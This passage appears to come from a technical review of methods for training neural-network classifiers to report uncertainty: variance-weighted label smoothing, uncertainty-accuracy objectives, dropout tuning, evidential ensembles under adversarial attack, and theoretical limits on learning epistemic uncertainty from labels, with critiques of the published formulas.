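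However, the network could get the same benefit by shrinking the lead to 1.1 and adding no noise, because the probabilities would again be 0.75 and 0.25. The loss depends only on the averaged probabilities, so a confident prediction with a lot of noise can have the same loss as a less confident one with none. The amount of noise a trained network reports must therefore depend on its architecture and the path training took, as well as on the data. This problem is smaller in regression, because the scatter of the labels around the mean is visible in the data.

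### Letting disagreement soften the label

Seo, Seo and Han (2018), in *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences*, use the variance over random passes to guide training. They had observed on CIFAR-100 that accuracy and confidence both fell as the variance over passes rose. Some of their networks used dropout, and others used stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers at random.

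For each training image $i$ they run $T$ passes, turn the spread into a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and average the following loss over the passes:

$$-(1-\alpha_i)\log p_y-\frac{\alpha_i}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log p_j$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the label and the second towards equal probabilities for all $C$ classes. Together they amount to label smoothing with a separate strength for each image. With 100 classes and $\alpha_i=0.1$, the target is 0.901 for the correct class and 0.001 for each of the others. With $\alpha_i=0$, the target is the ordinary label.

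The published definition of $\alpha_i$ doesn't fit this description. It is the average Bhattacharyya coefficient between each pass and the averaged prediction, which measures similarity and equals 1 when all passes agree. This definition would pull the images on which the passes agree towards equal probabilities. The method presumably uses one minus the coefficient. If two passes predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), that gives a weight of only 0.11, so the pull is weak even when the passes favour opposite classes.

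The table compares the ECE of this method with that of three alternatives. The constant pull adds a term of the same strength for every image, and its figures are for whichever of five strengths did best on the test results. Temperature scaling used 10% of the training images to choose the temperature. Tiny ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and network | Ordinary training | Best constant pull | Variance-weighted pull | Temperature scaling |
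|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.067 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.346 | 0.122 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-16-8 | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.027 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-40-12 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-16-8 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
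| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40-12 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.082 |

Weighting by variance improved calibration over ordinary training for seven of the eight networks. It beat the best constant pull for four networks, tied for one and lost for three, so its main advantage is that nobody has to find the right constant. A poorly chosen constant can make calibration worse. Averaged over the five strengths, the constant pull left half of the networks worse calibrated than ordinary training did.

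Temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six of eight cases, but it required holding out 10% of the training images. Seo and colleagues trained on all the images and obtained networks that were 1.2 to 5.6 percentage points more accurate than those trained on 90%. When they fitted the temperature on the training images instead, calibration was worse than with no scaling.

Accuracy was also higher than with ordinary training for all eight networks, by up to 2 points. Seo and colleagues suspect that part of this gain comes from training on several random passes per image. They used five passes because the benefit levelled off between five and ten. They got similar results when they started from an ordinarily trained network, which let them skip the repeated passes in at least 80% of training iterations.

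### Rewarding doubt on wrong answers

A more direct objective is to make the network certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. Tabarisaadi, Khosravi and colleagues (2022), in *An Optimized Uncertainty-Aware Training Framework for Neural Networks*, call a prediction certain if its entropy is below a threshold, which they set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then count four kinds of prediction: correct and certain (CC), incorrect and uncertain (IU), correct and uncertain (CU), and incorrect and certain (IC). Uncertainty accuracy is the share in the two desirable groups:

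$$\mathrm{UA}=\frac{CC+IU}{CC+IU+CU+IC}$$

If 80 of 100 predictions are right, 70 of those 80 are certain, and 12 of the 20 wrong predictions are uncertain, the uncertainty accuracy is (70 + 12) / 100, or 82%.

Like the variation ratio, these counts provide no gradient. Tabarisaadi and colleagues therefore estimate the distributions of entropy for correct and wrong training predictions, and include the KL divergence between them in the loss. A large divergence means little overlap. But the published formula adds the divergence with a positive weight, so minimising the loss would push the distributions together. To separate them as the text describes, the divergence would have to be subtracted. The method also requires wrong training predictions, and a network that fits its whole training set makes none.

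The tests used small, fully connected networks on two-class problems. The table gives accuracy, then uncertainty accuracy.

| Data | Trained for uncertainty accuracy | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Chest scans for COVID-19 | 79% / 72% | 83% / 64% |
| Two half-moons of points, low noise | 100% / 99.6% | 90% / 87% |
| Two half-moons of points, high noise | 82% / 80% | 83% / 70% |
| Random two-class points, high noise | 78% / 77% | 77% / 29% |

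On breast cancer data, the method reached 94% accuracy and 93% uncertainty accuracy, while an ensemble reached 93% and 88%. These differences may be less reliable than they look because the data sets are small. The chest scan set had 470 images, and each artificial set had 1,000 points.

The measure itself is a greater problem, because a network that calls every prediction certain has an uncertainty accuracy equal to its classification accuracy. Every uncertainty accuracy reported above is lower than the same network's classification accuracy. On the chest scans, calling every prediction certain would have raised uncertainty accuracy from 72% to 79%.

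Uncertainty accuracy can penalise a well-calibrated network for expressing doubt. If a prediction is right with probability $q$, marking it certain adds $q$ to the expected count of desirable outcomes, and marking it uncertain adds $1-q$. A two-class network's top probability is at least 0.5, so if the network is well calibrated, marking a prediction uncertain never adds more than marking it certain. The score also depends heavily on the threshold. Dropout was right on 77% of predictions, but its uncertainty accuracy of 29% means that at least 48% of all predictions were correct but marked uncertain. A different threshold might have changed the comparison completely, and Tabarisaadi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable one could improve results.

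### Tuning dropout for uncertainty accuracy

Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* by changing the network's settings as well as its weights. They use three search methods (grey wolf optimisation, Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm optimisation) to look for dropout rates and layer sizes that minimise cross-entropy plus the entropy of the passes. Their stated aim is low entropy for correct predictions and high entropy for wrong ones, but the published loss adds the entropy of every prediction, so it favours certainty even when the prediction is wrong.

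Their main data set has 7,135 heart scans for diagnosing myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. They took image features from a pretrained network and trained a small classifier on them. With ResNet-50 features, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Uncertainty accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.1% | 94.3% | 2.0% |
| With an entropy term, no search | 97.1% | 94.8% | 2.8% |
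| Grey wolf optimisation | 98.6% | 98.2% | 0.8% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 98.3% | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 98.4% | 98.3% | 1.2% |

Searching helped much more than the entropy term did. Across the seven combinations of real data and image features, the searches raised uncertainty accuracy above that of plain Monte Carlo dropout in 18 of 21 comparisons, while the entropy term alone did so in three of seven. Better dropout rates may not explain the whole gain, because the searches could also enlarge the hidden layers. Uncertainty accuracy exceeded ordinary accuracy in three of the 35 results on real data.

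An experiment on artificial points shows more clearly what changed, because all the networks had the same layer sizes. At the highest noise level, grey wolf optimisation left accuracy at 92.5% but raised uncertainty accuracy from 73.5% to 85.5% and cut the ECE from 9.5% to 4.5%. The average entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.23 for correct predictions and from 0.59 to 0.49 for wrong ones, assuming the published caption has the two groups the wrong way round. The network became more certain about both, as the published loss would suggest. The gap between the two averages widened from 0.19 to 0.26, so the change did more than move correct predictions below the threshold.

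### Using trained uncertainty to choose ensemble members

Uncertainty training can also be used to choose which member of an ensemble should answer. Each member outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive parameter per class. The average probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, and a larger sum means less spread around that average. For two classes, (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give an average of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Training a network to output these parameters is called evidential deep learning, after the work of Sensoy and colleagues (2018).

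*Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds an ensemble of ten members from one pretrained network. The members share its weights, but each multiplies them by its own small set of factors, and a training term makes these factors differ between members. Each training step also attacks the images with 20 steps of PGD. The loss rewards a difference between a member's uncertainty on the original image and on the attacked one, up to a cap. It also rewards correct combined predictions on attacked images. Uncertain members have little influence on the combined prediction, so a member may misclassify an attacked image as long as it is uncertain about it. For each test image, the ensemble returns the answer of its least uncertain member.

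The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 or 16 brightness levels. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes these changes on other networks. In a direct attack, the attacker knows all the weights of the network being attacked.

| Method | Unaltered | Transfer, 8 / 16 | Direct, 8 / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain of ten members | 90.0% | 74.4% / 75.8% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
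| Average of the same ten members | 83.4% | 67.7% / 72.4% | – |
| Least uncertain member, adversarially trained start | 85.1% | 82.7% / 83.2% | 37.4% / 43.3% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 74.8% | 73.2% / 72.3% | 48.1% / 22.8% |

The transfer results are good evidence that the uncertainties carry information. At a limit of 8, only 1.7 of the ten members were right on average, so picking one at random would have given about 17% accuracy, while picking the least uncertain member gave 74.4%.

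The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Without an adversarially trained starting network, a direct attack reduced accuracy to almost zero. When training started from an adversarially trained network, accuracy was higher at a limit of 16 than at 8. Accuracy under the worst permitted change can't rise with the limit, because every change allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16. The attack at 16 must therefore have missed changes that would have fooled the network, and the true accuracy at that limit is at most 37.4%. The adversarially trained networks used for comparison were also weak. Even on unaltered images, they were much less accurate than the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

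The direct attack also targeted the average of the members, which the ensemble doesn't use. An informed attacker would search for a change that makes one member wrong but very certain, so that the selection rule would choose that member. Qin and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to the difficulty of finding out which member will answer, and describe an attacker who knows every weight as an extreme case.

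### Shrinking the variance without learning more

Under any objective that rewards low variance over dropout passes, a network can learn to reduce the variance by becoming less sensitive to dropout, without gaining any information about the input. Suppose a logit should average 4 and the dropout rate is 0.5. If a single unit produces the logit, contributing 8 when on and 0 when off, the standard deviation over passes is 4. If a hundred units each contribute 0.08 when on, the average is still 4 but the standard deviation falls to 0.4. In general, spreading the same signal evenly over $k$ units divides the variance by $k$.

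Ordinary training already pushes the forward passes toward agreement, since every pass is trained to predict the label. The passes therefore tend to agree on memorised training images, and for those images the loss used by Seo and colleagues reduces to plain cross-entropy. On images where the passes disagree, the loss trains every pass to give a flatter prediction, which also brings the passes closer together. Mean variance would probably be a worse score for such a network than for an ordinary one, because training makes some of the uncertainty appear as flatter individual predictions instead of disagreement between passes.

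The loophole matters less if the user reads only the single prediction. Confidence can be tested on labelled images, and the method usually did well on that test. The loophole is more serious for anyone who treats a fall in dropout variance during training as a sign that the network has learned more.

### Labels don't identify epistemic uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raise a more fundamental objection to training networks that output a distribution over probabilities. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, they argue that minimising a loss on labels does not train such a network to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

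The main example is a coin with an unknown probability of heads, $\theta$. The network reports a distribution $Q$ over $\theta$, and a common loss averages the ordinary loss over $Q$. Suppose that seven of ten tosses were heads. If $Q$ puts all its weight on 0.7, the average log loss is 0.611. If it puts half on 0.6 and half on 0.8, the loss is 0.636. Log loss is convex, so any spread raises the average, and the best report is complete certainty that $\theta$ is 0.7. The same report is best after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. A Bayesian who starts from a flat distribution would have a standard deviation of 0.13 after the ten tosses and 0.005 after the 10,000.

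Developers of these networks knew about the pull towards certainty and added a penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from a flat distribution. With log loss and a share $h$ of heads, the best report is then a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

$$1+\frac{h}{\lambda}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\frac{1-h}{\lambda}$$

The parameters don't depend on the number of tosses, because the penalty applies to each training example and so grows with the data. For $h=0.7$ and $\lambda=0.1$, they are (8, 4), which is what the Bayesian would report after ten tosses. But the network would still report (8, 4) after 10,000 tosses. The penalty gives the right answer only when $\lambda$ is one divided by the number of tosses, so the choice of $\lambda$ determines how much uncertainty the network reports.

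Bengs and colleagues prove this formally. They require uncertainty to fall on average as data accumulate, and the report to converge on the true probability. Without a penalty, the usual losses, including log loss and squared error, fail to meet these requirements. With the penalty, a $\lambda$ that is too small violates the first requirement and one that is too large violates the second. The proofs do not rule out a range of values in between, though they expect tighter bounds to narrow it. Letting $\lambda$ shrink as the data grow would help, but then the user would control the uncertainty from outside.

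The problem is milder in their simulations than in the theory. For a fair coin and $\lambda=1$, the entropy of the report fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 8.2 after 100 and 3.2 after 100,000, where a flat distribution has 9.97 bits and complete certainty has zero. One would expect such a steady fall if the penalty counted once for the whole data set, so the simulations seem to use a different loss from the one in the theorems. They do confirm that the reported uncertainty depends on $\lambda$. After 100,000 tosses, the entropy was 4.9 bits with $\lambda=10$ and zero with $\lambda=0.00001$.

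*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extends the negative result to loss functions in general. It concludes that no loss seems to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty the way log loss rewards honest probabilities.

Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, so they expect the same loss from any given report. No loss can therefore make an honest report of their belief the uniquely best choice for each of them. Two tosses of the same coin would help distinguish the beliefs, because the second person expects identical results, but most data sets have only one label per image, the equivalent of one toss.

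### Replies and recent work

The objection doesn't affect all the methods equally. A regression network's learned variance describes noise, which the network can learn from labels if there are enough near each input. Seo and colleagues train ordinary class probabilities, which a network can also learn from labels. The Dirichlet outputs of Qin and colleagues are open to the objection, because their loss closely resembles the penalised one. But their ensemble uses those outputs only to rank its members, and a ranking can be useful even if the amounts of uncertainty are arbitrary.

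Recent defences of evidential deep learning are mostly of this practical kind. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which trains such a network to estimate from users' clicks how relevant search results are, concedes that its training doesn't in theory converge on a distribution of the right shape. It treats the output as a heuristic and relies on an entropy term and early stopping to prevent the collapse into complete certainty. This is workable for someone who needs a rough proxy. It also confirms the point about control, since the strength of the entropy term and the stopping time help determine how much uncertainty the network reports.

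*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) accepts that a network can't learn to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully by minimising a loss, but warns against concluding that such uncertainty has no value for decision makers. The theorems are about what training rewards, so they don't establish whether a particular score helps a doctor decide which scans to recheck.

Other work proposes better tests or a different theoretical foundation. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely examined whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty are calibrated, and proposes a notion of epistemic calibration for classifiers that output distributions over probabilities. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives a training objective from possibility theory, which rates each candidate from impossible to fully possible and doesn't require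 the ratings to sum to one. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can rate every value of $\theta$ as fully possible without implying that each is equally probable. The resulting network still outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as an approximation. A better derivation gives the penalty a clearer justification, but labels alone still can't distinguish two beliefs that predict the same average. Any difference between them has to come from the assumptions built into the objective.
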